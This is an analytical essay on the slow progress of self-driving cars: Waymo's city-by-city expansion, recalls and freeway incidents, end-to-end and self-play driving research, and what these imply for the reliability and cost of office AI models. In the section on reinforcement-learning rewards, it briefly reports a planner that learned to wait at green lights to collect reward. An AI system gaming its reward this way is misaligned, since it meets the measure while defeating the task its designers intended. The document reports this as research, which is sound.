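Karpathy thinks driving has taken so long partly because mistakes do so much harm, and he grants that many jobs don't have this problem. He argues that serious software does, since one security hole can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel pointed out that people make a driving mistake only about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. He added that models produce code so constantly that they would get through seven years' worth much sooner. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would cover seven years of one person's working hours in about an hour and a half.

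How reliable a model has to be for an office task depends on what a mistake costs. Using a model saves money if

s > e × c

where *s* is the saving per task, *e* is the error rate and *c* is the cost of an error. Suppose a model saves $10 on each expense report and a mistake costs $50 to put right. It is worth using with any error rate below 20%, so it doesn't even need its first nine. If it saves $10 on each bank transfer but a mistake loses $100,000 for good, its error rate has to be below 0.01%, which is four nines. The same accounts department may do both jobs in one afternoon.

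A company can also change a task so that mistakes can be caught before they take effect, for example by having a person approve each transfer the model prepares, or by holding a payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it. These safeguards take labour and time, but they are much easier to add to a payment than to a left turn. Proving reliability also takes less time. By the 3/F rule, 3,000 expense reports without a mistake would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000. If checking a report takes ten minutes, that is 500 hours of work, compared with 12.5 years for RAND's fleet.

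A self-driving car in an unfamiliar situation must act within seconds, even if only to stop safely, whereas an office model can usually pass the file to a person. People would then keep doing the work that the model's training didn't cover, provided the model detects those cases. After 10,000 random encounters, that would be under 1% of the work at a = 2 and 24% at a = 1.2. The main effect of a heavy tail in offices may therefore be a smaller saving in labour, and a company could profit from automating three-quarters of a job long before anyone could automate all of it.

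Karpathy conceded that work on a computer should change much faster than anything involving the physical world. But he pointed out that driving is only one of thousands of things people do, and that software engineering alone covers a wider range of problems than driving does. Patel suggested that language models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving teams spent years building, so moving to a new kind of work might be like taking a finished robotaxi to another city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because models still have many gaps.

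We could roughly measure how heavy the tail of office work is by counting the kinds of situation that appear exactly once. The expected number of these in *n* encounters is the sum of n × p(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing it by *n* gives almost exactly the unseen mass. So if a company sorts 1,000 invoices by the problem each one raises, and 80 problems appear only once, about 8% of future invoices will raise a new one. If 10,000 invoices contain 250 such problems, the share has fallen to 2.5%, which suggests that *a* is about 2. If they contain about 550, the share is 5.5% and *a* is closer to 1.2.

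How much each added scenario helps depends on which situations count as the same. Invoices, for example, can be sorted so finely that each is unique or so coarsely that all are alike. For a company training a model, two invoices are of the same kind if practice on one prepares the model for the other. The same invoices therefore contain fewer kinds of situation for a model that transfers what it learns more widely.

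Office work also has a danger that the formulas leave out, because they assume situations arrive at random. A fraudster who finds one kind of invoice that a model mishandles will send many more like it. Other rare situations affect many users at once. Snyder mentions a power cut in San Francisco that switched off traffic lights across the city, so many driverless cars faced the same unfamiliar problem at the same time. A change in the tax rules could cause the same trouble for every company that uses the same model, and the people who normally take over difficult cases would all be needed in the same week.

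## What does it cost to take a robotaxi to another city?

A robotaxi company can take on rare situations gradually, because it decides where, when and in what weather its cars drive. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It reached its 14th city in September 2026, according to Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). The company had to repeat some of its preparation in each city, but other work carried over. A laboratory that takes a model from one occupation to another would similarly have to repeat some work and could reuse some.

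### Drawing the boundary

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer designed it for. It might include the ordinary streets of a 50-square-mile area at any hour, but exclude freeways, snow and heavy rain. The developer only has to show that the car is safe within those limits, and can widen them one condition at a time.

Some limits are easy to enforce. If freeways are out of bounds, the software leaves them out of every route. Others depend on conditions that can change during a trip. A car may set off on a dry street and meet floodwater ten minutes later, so it has to detect that it is leaving its domain and stop somewhere safe. MYCIN's builders also had a domain in mind, but the program couldn't detect that a cholera patient was outside it.

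### From mapping to open service

Waymo widens its domain in roughly the same order in each city:

1. Its cars map the streets, and specialists sit at the wheel while the software drives.
2. Engineers compare the driving with a proven baseline and adjust the software to local peculiarities.
3. Employees ride with nobody at the wheel.
4. Waymo invites members of the public, a few at a time.
5. Anyone with the app can hail a car.
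6. Waymo adds airports, freeways and new districts.

In Denver, Waymo spent several months mapping roads, training the software, building local teams and talking to residents, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. By late August 2026, dozens of its new Ojai minivans had been carrying employees around the city for more than a month, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported. Public rides began on 1 September. Waymo chose Denver partly for its snow, which the Ojai was designed to handle. Its planned German service will also start with mapping and specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

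Waymo goes through a shorter version of the same steps when it adds a new kind of road. For its Phoenix airport service, Waymo (2022) planned to start with specialists riding along, then carry employees between the airport and downtown, and later include selected members of the public. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, its freeway service in Phoenix also began with safety drivers, then carried employees, and then paying customers.

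Waymo also needs permission, which better software doesn't automatically bring. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved driverless operation in San Diego in November 2025, and Waymo promised to start carrying riders there in mid-2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. But Waymo also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which came in mid-August 2026, about two weeks before the first public rides. The launch date may therefore have depended more on the permit than on the driving.

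### Has entering a city become quicker?

Waymo and its parent company reported the ride counts, which appear in OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week* (2024), WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* and TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Most of the fleet sizes below come from safety recalls that covered the whole fleet, as reported in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The September figure comes from *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026).

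| Date | Metropolitan areas with public service | Vehicles | Paid rides a week | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 (Phoenix) | | | CBS News |
| Early 2024 | | | 50,000 | OODA Loop |
| October 2024 | 3 | | over 150,000 | OODA Loop |
| Late 2025 | 5 | about 3,000 | | CBS News; CBS News |
| February 2026 | 10 | | over 400,000, in the six areas already open | WLRN |
| May 2026 | 11 | 3,791 | over 500,000 | WPXI |
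| September 2026 | 14 | over 4,000 | | *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* |
| Late October 2026 | 15 | | over 500,000 | TechCentral.ie |
| November 2026 | | 4,488 | | Rivers |

In February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said Waymo was "on track" for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year, according to SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026). Weekly rides grew by about a quarter over the next eight months, so they would have had to double in the last two months of the year to reach the goal. Waymo also stopped using freeways altogether during those two months. As December began, the company looked almost certain to miss its target by a wide margin.

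The number of cities has grown much faster than the number of rides because most of the new services are small. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figures for 1 September, when San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had at least 2,600 of roughly 3,800 cars. Dallas had 100 cars for 50 square miles, and San Diego, Tampa and Denver had only dozens each. State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, or around two-thirds of Waymo's total.

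Entry itself does seem to have become faster. The dates on which supervised testing began are patchy, and in San Diego it started only "earlier this year", according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). That makes eight months at most before the first public riders. The later stages are easier to date:

| City | Employees ride without a driver | First public riders | Open to everyone | Months from employees to everyone |
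|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | March 2022 | 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
| Dallas | about December 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 | about 8 |
| San Antonio | about December 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 | about 10 |
| San Diego | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | about 3 |
| Tampa | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | about 3 |

Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022) describes how the San Francisco rides began, with an engineer going to get coffee. Fast Company (2025) gives the date of the employee stage in Texas. The 4 August edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announces the Dallas opening, and the 14 October edition covers the last three cities.

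Most of these dates are Waymo's own, but outsiders could check them by trying to hail a car. The time between them depends on more than the software. San Francisco was the company's first dense city, and part of the 27 months was spent getting permission to charge fares. Waymo also decides when to begin each stage, so it could shorten the intervals by preparing for longer beforehand. A service with dozens of cars in 50 square miles is easier to open than one that covers a whole city, although expansion can be quick afterwards. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

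Waymo (2025) claims that the local peculiarities it has to deal with are "becoming fewer with every city". In 2022, its examples had been snow in New York and human-like mannequins in Los Angeles. This is the most interesting explanation for the speed, but only the company's word supports it. Waymo could provide good evidence by publishing how many software changes each city needed, or how well an unmodified car drove there on its first day.

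Waymo also doesn't publish what it spends on each city. The closest available figure is the operating loss Alphabet reports for Other Bets, which combines Waymo with some smaller businesses. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) puts that loss at $2.05 billion for July to September 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. If Waymo caused the whole loss and provided 500,000 rides a week, it lost about $315 a ride. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2024, with a loss of $1.1 billion and 100,000 to 150,000 rides a week, gives roughly $560 to $850. The loss per ride has therefore probably fallen a lot, but it includes spending on research and future launches, so we can't tell from it whether the 14th city cost less to enter than the fourth.

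### What the cars met when the boundary widened

Several problems became public only after Waymo had entered new cities or new kinds of road. In 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 cases, at least five of them after an update that was supposed to fix the problem. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, and that most of the violations under review had happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

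Stopped school buses are common on weekday mornings in term time, and Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles by early 2026. Rarity therefore doesn't explain this failure very well, although Mawakana called an earlier school-bus incident an "edge case". The cars had encountered stopped school buses before, and the software still sometimes handled them wrongly, even after engineers had worked on the problem.

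The next problem was flooding. In April 2026 two empty cars drove into high water in San Antonio, and one of them was swept into a creek. Crews took four days to recover it. On the day of the second incident Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. It recalled the fleet soon afterwards, and in May it suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets. Restricting where and when the cars drive is a fast way to make them safer, but customers lose the service in bad weather, when they are least likely to want to walk.

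Freeways have caused the most trouble. Waymo had been aiming for them since 2009 and opened them to the public in November 2025, first in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Dmitri Dolgov, its other co-chief executive, said freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports. An engineering director at Waymo warned in the same article that construction and police activity can be different there. Both were right:

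- In April and May 2026, cars drove past ramp closures and into construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June.
- At the end of July it began returning to freeways with corrected software.
- Between 1 October and 9 November, cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed lanes. On 5 November, three drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.
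- On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere else and recalled all 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a remedy.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but a fault in handling police hand signals did lead to a crash. On 8 May a robotaxi stopped when an officer told it to, and passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A human driver would easily have remembered the officer for those few seconds. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November.

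The San Francisco power failure in December 2025 also overloaded the remote employees who help Waymo's cars. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an employee. Waymo said afterwards that there were so many requests at once that responses were delayed. Cars stood still in traffic. At the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several got stuck in traffic until their batteries ran out.

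The cars' overall crash rate has nonetheless fallen. Hubbard reports that collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though the fleet drove 18% more miles. The third-quarter rate of 6 collisions per million miles, which includes trivial contact, was the lowest of the seven quarters with comparable figures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports a falling crash rate in federal data. A company can therefore become safer on average but keep failing in a few situations, and a regulator may still stop it because of those failures.

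### People, garages and capital

A driverless taxi saves the driver's wages, but people still have to support it. In California, remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of help grew in proportion to the miles driven.

The average workload is modest. If each request took two minutes, which is only a guess, a fleet of more than 2,000 cars would need about 59 hours of work a day. But requests can surge, as they did in the power failure, so the company has to either pay people who are idle most of the time or accept that cars will sometimes wait.

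Cars also need charging, cleaning and repair near where they operate. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas* reports that the car-rental company Avis manages the fleet and its maintenance there. Miles driven without a rider earn no fare, and in the third quarter they made up 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, or that cars were preparing for new districts. Either would make expansion more expensive.

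Waymo pays for its vehicles too, unlike a ride-hailing app whose drivers use their own. It eventually wants to add tens of thousands a year. At an assumed $100,000 each, 30,000 cars would cost $3 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and took out its first loan, for $5 billion, in October. Software can lower some of these costs, for example by reducing miles driven without passengers, but a hundred more cars will always cost roughly a hundred times as much as one.

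### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran hundreds of driverless cars and was once Waymo's closest rival. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. Cruise halted driverless service in all its cities, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, saying that expansion would take too much time and money. The closure is poor evidence that the driving could never have worked, because Cruise had lost its regulator's trust and its owner no longer wanted to pay the recurring costs.

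Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. By September 2026 it was offering rides without a driver in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, among other places. It hopes that one trained system will need little preparation for each city. A city can mean a few cars in a few neighbourhoods, so reaching these six in about 15 months doesn't show that Tesla is expanding faster than Waymo. The Los Angeles Times judged in July that Tesla was nowhere near Waymo's scale. Without public figures on miles driven and human help for each city, the number of cities also doesn't show that Tesla has found a cheaper way to expand. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab a day after the car's launch in Austin.

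### Which costs would a new occupation bring?

A laboratory that has trained a model to do bookkeeping and now wants it to process insurance claims could reuse a good deal. The comparison with robotaxis suggests roughly this division:

| How often the cost comes up | Robotaxi | Office model |
|---|---|---|
| Once, apart from upkeep | basic driving, simulators | reading documents, using browsers and spreadsheets |
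| Once for each fault, if the repair works | stopping for school buses | not paying the same invoice twice |
| In each new place or occupation | mapping, local testing | specialist tasks and verifiers, tests on real claims |
| For each authority or customer | permits, local partners | licences, access to files, the company's own rules |
| As long as the service runs | remote help, cleaning, charging | human review, compute |

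Suppose the general training costs $500 million, each occupation costs $20 million to enter, and human review costs 50 cents a task. Before review, fifty occupations would cost $1.5 billion, or $30 million each. With 500 occupations, the average falls to $21 million, but it cannot fall below the $20 million entry cost. If people in each occupation give the model 100 million tasks a year, review adds $50 million a year per occupation, which is more than the cost of entry.

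The picture changes if each occupation makes the next one easier to enter, as Waymo says its cities do. If each costs 10% less than the one before, the total cost of entry approaches

20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200

million dollars, however many occupations the laboratory adds. At a constant $20 million, fifty would already cost $1 billion. The costs can't really keep falling like this, because a licence or a round of tests on real claims has some minimum price. Still, a laboratory could find out early which way its costs are going by recording how many new tasks each occupation needs before the model is good enough to use.

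A model that does office work can also have an operational design domain. An insurer might let it settle claims for broken windscreens under $1,000 and send everything else to a person. The dollar limit is as easy to enforce as a ban on freeways. A forged receipt for $900 is more like the flooded street, because the claim appears to be within the limits and the model has to detect the problem itself.

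## Did end-to-end learning free driving systems from covering cases one by one?

Developers of self-driving cars used to write many rules for particular traffic situations, as builders of expert systems did for infections and disk drives. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo now rely mainly on neural networks that learn to drive. Their engineers write far fewer rules, but they still have to find rare situations, add them to the training data and check that the car handles them.

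### A police officer at a red light

The older design, a modular driving stack, splits the software into parts. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning chooses a path. An end-to-end system uses one trained network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a planned path. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, write that a modular stack is easier to debug. But engineers usually decide what its parts can pass to each other with certain scenarios in mind, so the stack may struggle in new ones.

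Suppose a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. In a simplified modular stack, which isn't any company's actual code, engineers have to provide for the officer in several places:

1. Perception labels objects from a fixed list. If the list only has "pedestrian", somebody must add a label for people directing traffic, and more labels for their hand signals.
2. The data that perception sends to the other parts needs a field for the signal.
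3. Prediction needs to know that this person will probably stay in the road, not cross it.
4. Planning has a rule to stop at red lights, which now needs an exception. The exception needs conditions of its own, because the officer may be waving at another lane.

Some of these parts may also be trained networks, but even an excellent hand-signal detector is useless if the planner can't receive its output.

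In the simplest end-to-end system, developers record people driving and train a network to choose the path the driver took. If enough recordings show drivers obeying an officer who waves them through a red light, the network can learn to do the same without anyone labeling officers or writing an exception to the red-light rule.

Getting enough recordings of rare cases is difficult. Suppose the recordings contain a million ordinary stops at red lights and 200 cases in which an officer waved the driver through. A network that ignores officers would still match the human driver 99.98% of the time. Engineers therefore have to look for more recordings of officers, or use the existing ones more often in training. They also have to test whether the network is responding to the hand signal or to a police car parked nearby.

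The company may also have to write a rule for the officer after training. If it adds a safety check that blocks any path through a red light, the check will block the correct path when an officer directs the car through, unless somebody writes an exception.

### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo changed

Tesla once preferred the modular approach because it was easier to debug. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company then found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla scrapped its old code and switched to an end-to-end design. Wayve, a British company that trains a single network to do the whole driving task, argues that such a network can adapt more easily to new cities.

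Waymo's researchers tried a similar design in EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA receives camera images, the car's recent positions and an instruction such as "turn left", and writes the planned path as coordinates in ordinary text. It doesn't need a detailed map, and people don't have to label paths for training because each recording already shows where the car went.

Gemini was also trained on internet data before any driving data. It may therefore be able to interpret an officer's hand signal even if few driving recordings contain one. This earlier training is probably the best reason to hope that a driving system can handle a situation nobody prepared it for. Hwang and colleagues show EMMA handling some unusual scenes, but we can't estimate from a set of examples how often it would fail.

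EMMA does better when it describes the scene and its decision before giving the path. To train the decision step, the researchers sorted driving decisions into 12 categories, such as "Keep speed, then brake", using simple rules about changes in speed. Engineers still wrote these categories, but they are general enough to cover the case of the officer without adding a thirteenth.

EMMA wasn't ready to drive a robotaxi. It couldn't use lidar or radar to measure distance. It processed at most four video frames at a time, so it could easily lose track of an officer hidden behind passing traffic, the situation that led to a Waymo crash in May 2026. It was also hard to verify, because it could produce a path without listing the objects it had taken into account. Even when it produced a list and an explanation, nothing guaranteed that they matched the path.

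Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a compromise between end-to-end learning and explicit descriptions of the road. Waymo trains the parts of its newer foundation model together, so a mistake in the planned path can change how the model perceives the road. The parts exchange learned numerical codes, which can carry information that no engineer thought to define. But the model also lists objects and road features explicitly, and Waymo uses these to check the car's plans and run simulations. One component quickly combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and another, trained using Gemini, helps with rare situations.

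Waymo (2026) adds that a separate AI system in the car monitors every path the main software proposes. The company calls this layer "non-negotiable" and says a single network that turns pixels into steering would be too hard to understand when it fails. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), pointing out that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this view, because a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up. But its own record somewhat supports the idea that better learning isn't enough, since its cars kept passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

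### Can a car learn without watching people drive?

A system that imitates people can learn only from recorded situations. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, avoided recordings by letting simulated road users practise against each other. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each a destination. It used eight maps with a total of 136 km of road, which it stretched and flipped for variety.

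One small network controlled all the road users. They earned reward for reaching their destinations and lost it for collisions, running red lights and sudden movements. The researchers varied how much each reward and penalty counted, so some drivers were cautious and a few would drive against traffic. Nobody scripted any situations, but the cars learned to merge in turn, find their way through traffic jams and turn around when the road ahead was blocked.

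A full training run covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. At under $5 per million km, it cost less than $8,000, the price of four training tasks at $2,000 each.

The researchers then tested the network on three benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without any further training. It beat the previous best system on each, even though that system had been designed or trained for that benchmark. On Waymax, which uses recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In many of the others, the scenario began with the car already touching somebody, or a simulated vehicle swerved into it. Outsiders might judge some of these cases differently, but even all 187 collisions amount to only 0.4% of the scenarios.

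In another test, a car averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the paper gives an American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. These figures don't show that the network drives more safely than people. For the test, the researchers reduced the random disturbances to the cars' movements, let the network make decisions more often and set every road user to put safety first. The network also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of working them out from camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody should make claims about real roads until the method has been transferred to them.

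Self-play is very good at finding new conflicts between vehicles, so engineers don't have to think of them all. But driving systems trained in GIGAFLOW, like those trained in General Motors' Boxworld, can't learn about things the simulator leaves out. GIGAFLOW's road users, for example, don't give hand signals.

### Why did hand-written rules keep winning?

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found in *CaRL* that planners with hand-written rules still did best on the CARLA and nuPlan benchmarks among the systems they compared. They gave every planner accurate information about the surrounding objects, so the results reflect planning rather than perception.

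| Type of planner | CARLA | nuPlan, with traffic that reacts to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 73 | 92.1 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 90.6 |
| Best planner trained only by imitation | 62 | 82.7 |
| Best earlier reinforcement learning | 22 | not tested |

The rule-based planner had an unfair advantage on CARLA. This version of the benchmark has only seven types of dangerous situation, and the planner is given the type of each one in advance and has special rules for some of them. Jaeger and colleagues think it is unrealistic to extend this approach to all the rare situations on real roads. nuPlan mostly tests everyday driving, and general rules about keeping a safe distance and staying in lane can handle much of that.

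Imitation has a different weakness. A careful human driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small mistake can therefore put the network in a position that wasn't in its training data, where it may make a bigger one. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the network trains on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

But earlier reinforcement-learning planners often had rules hidden in their rewards. They were rewarded for matching a desired speed, position and direction that a hand-written planner had calculated. One of them sometimes learned to wait at green lights, because standing still at a red light counted as driving at the desired speed, and by staying there it could earn that reward again at the next red.

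CaRL's reward is much simpler. At each step the car earns

RC × p − T

where RC is the percentage of the route it has just completed, p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for lesser faults such as speeding, and T is a deduction for the most serious ones. A collision also ends the drive, so the car can't earn anything more. The reward says where the car should get to and what it must avoid, but leaves the network to work out how.

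This made it possible to train on much more experience. Developers can speed up training by using larger batches, which means collecting more samples before each round of updates to the weights. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the batch size, the score of a planner trained with the older kind of reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score with the simple reward rose from 21 to 38. They then increased CaRL's training from 10 million samples to 300 million, again with larger batches, and its score rose from 31 to 64.

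GIGAFLOW reportedly beat the best hand-designed system on nuPlan after training on roughly 2,000 times as many simulated steps as CaRL. CaRL's narrow loss there may therefore reflect limited training more than a lasting advantage for rules.

Even so, simple rewards contain some traffic law. In CaRL, running a red light ends the drive and deducts a point, so a car that correctly obeyed the officer and went through the light would get the same deduction as one that crashed. To teach the car to obey the officer, someone would have to write the exception into the reward instead of the planner.

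### Does practice on some roads help on others?

Jaeger and colleagues didn't test CaRL in new towns, but Li, Peng and colleagues (2020) had earlier run a similar test with other networks in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*. They built a simulator called PGDrive that joins seven kinds of road piece, such as curves, forks and roundabouts, into new maps. They trained each network on between one and 1,000 maps and tested them all on the same set of unseen maps.

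Networks trained on one map did well there but badly elsewhere. With more training maps, they reached their destinations more often and crashed less on unseen roads, until they did about as well there as on their training roads. The networks did transfer what they had learned, but the test maps used the same seven pieces in new arrangements, so the results don't show whether a network could handle a feature it had never encountered, such as a level crossing.

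Driving new arrangements of familiar pieces wasn't easy either. Li and colleagues trained one group of networks on 300 maps with one piece each and another on 100 maps with three pieces each, so the total number of pieces was the same. Both groups learned to drive their training maps, but the group trained only on single pieces did worse on new three-piece maps.

GIGAFLOW's results are stronger evidence of transfer, since its network trained on artificial maps and then drove well on maps of real cities. Traffic keeps left in some of those cities, but flipping the training maps had probably given the network practice at that too.

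Varying the roads may matter less than varying how other drivers behave. In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared two sets of about 800 simulated highway scenarios. One had ordinary traffic with random speeds and densities. For the other, the researchers designed 24 kinds of situation, such as changing lanes between two cars, and used a program to generate variations. Training on the designed situations worked better even for random traffic, where the network passed 90% of tests, compared with 78% after training on random traffic itself.

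In another comparison, the researchers varied either the roads or the other drivers' behaviour. Varying behaviour led to collisions in 2.2% of tests, compared with 7.0% for varying roads. They note that their method already had a good deal of built-in knowledge about road layouts, which may have made extra roads less useful.

Zhang and colleagues' results favour designing cases by hand, while GIGAFLOW succeeded without doing so. The amount of practice plausibly explains the difference. Eight hundred random scenarios may contain very few dangerous merges, but 1.6 billion km of crowded driving will contain a great many. GIGAFLOW's training also discarded up to 80% of the experience collected, mostly uneventful stretches from which the system had little left to learn. When simulation is cheap enough, a developer can let interesting situations arise by chance and filter out the rest.

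### How much does more recorded driving help?

Recorded driving is much more expensive than GIGAFLOW's, but it shows how real people behave. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of recordings from Waymo cars with a person driving. They trained 84 models of different sizes to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, given the previous five. The best prediction error at each level of compute C roughly followed

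aC^b + L

where a, b and L are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while L is the error that would remain.

According to the fitted trends, the best way to use ten times as much compute is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. With the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much driving is straight ahead that a model needs a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

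Better prediction also led to better driving in simulation. The researchers adapted the models to drive a car along a given route for 30 seconds, and counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose. The researchers warn that they tested too small a range of compute to establish a law relating the two, so nobody can use the trend to estimate how much compute would make a car safe.

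Here the model, the data and the compute grew together, which may be necessary to benefit from more recordings. That could explain the apparent conflict with the earlier Waymo experiment, where the amount of training stayed fixed and ten times as many random recordings hardly reduced collisions.

The choice of recordings still matters. Baniodeh and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues on end-to-end models trained on up to 30,000 hours of driving. The models improved steadily with more data, and including more examples of rare situations brought large further gains.

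A model can also learn something about driving from recordings of other people's cars. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own path out of the training data, ten miles of observing other road users taught the model about as much as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. If that holds for rare situations, a car could learn from watching an officer wave other drivers through. But Waymo's own vehicles recorded all the observations, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

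The remaining error, L, may have several causes, including repeated data and the basic unpredictability of traffic. The researchers also suspect that their models received too little information. The input consisted of positions, speeds, road lines and traffic lights, not camera images. That format would leave out an officer's hand signal, even with a hundred times as many hours of data. An end-to-end design helps because it keeps more of what the sensors recorded.

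### Can outsiders tell whose approach is better?

Crash reports and takeover counts describe real driving, which simulations can't replace, but they measure a whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of streets, safety checks and remote staff. Waymo's falling crash rate in California therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from end-to-end training. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the software either, since Tesla relies mainly on cameras and Waymo also uses lidar and radar.

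The choice of streets alone can make a comparison between companies very misleading. Suppose two companies have equally good software, which needs help once every 100 miles downtown and once every 1,000 miles in the suburbs. The first company drives half its miles downtown and needs help 5.5 times per 1,000 miles. The second drives a tenth of its miles there and needs help 1.9 times. The second company could truthfully advertise that its cars need help about a third as often.

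Results from an unmodified car's first days in a new city would help test Wayve's claim and Waymo's, if the training data included nothing from that city and someone outside the company chose the route. To isolate the effect of the end-to-end design, Wayve would also need to run a modular system in the same car on the same streets.

A handful of cars could drive 3,000 miles in a few weeks. By the 3/F rule, doing so without a takeover would be good evidence that they need help less than once every 1,000 miles. That result would be useful for judging transfer, but a car that needs help that often is still far from ready to drive without anyone at the wheel.

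### What work is left for the engineers?

Learning has replaced much of the work of writing rules, but it may not save labour in a given situation. To deal with the police officer, engineers on a modular system write labels and exceptions. Engineers on a learned system search for recordings, adjust the training data, add officers to the simulator and prepare tests, which could easily take longer.

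End-to-end learning saves work when training on one situation helps with others. A rule about police officers doesn't cover a road worker holding up a stop sign, but a network that has learned to follow officers may need only a few examples of road workers, especially if it has already learned from internet text and pictures what they do. The experiments with new maps make this plausible, but none measured how many fewer examples a new kind of situation would need.

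Testing is harder to avoid. Retraining can change how a network behaves in any situation, so developers have to repeat old tests after each update. If a company keeps 50,000 test scenes, each 30 seconds long, and runs 100 variations of each, it has to simulate about 41,700 hours of driving. GIGAFLOW could do this in about seven minutes, but it doesn't produce the camera images that an end-to-end system needs. Hwang and colleagues describe the computation needed to produce those images as an obstacle to thorough testing. If each machine simulated them in real time, 1,000 machines would need nearly two days to test each update.

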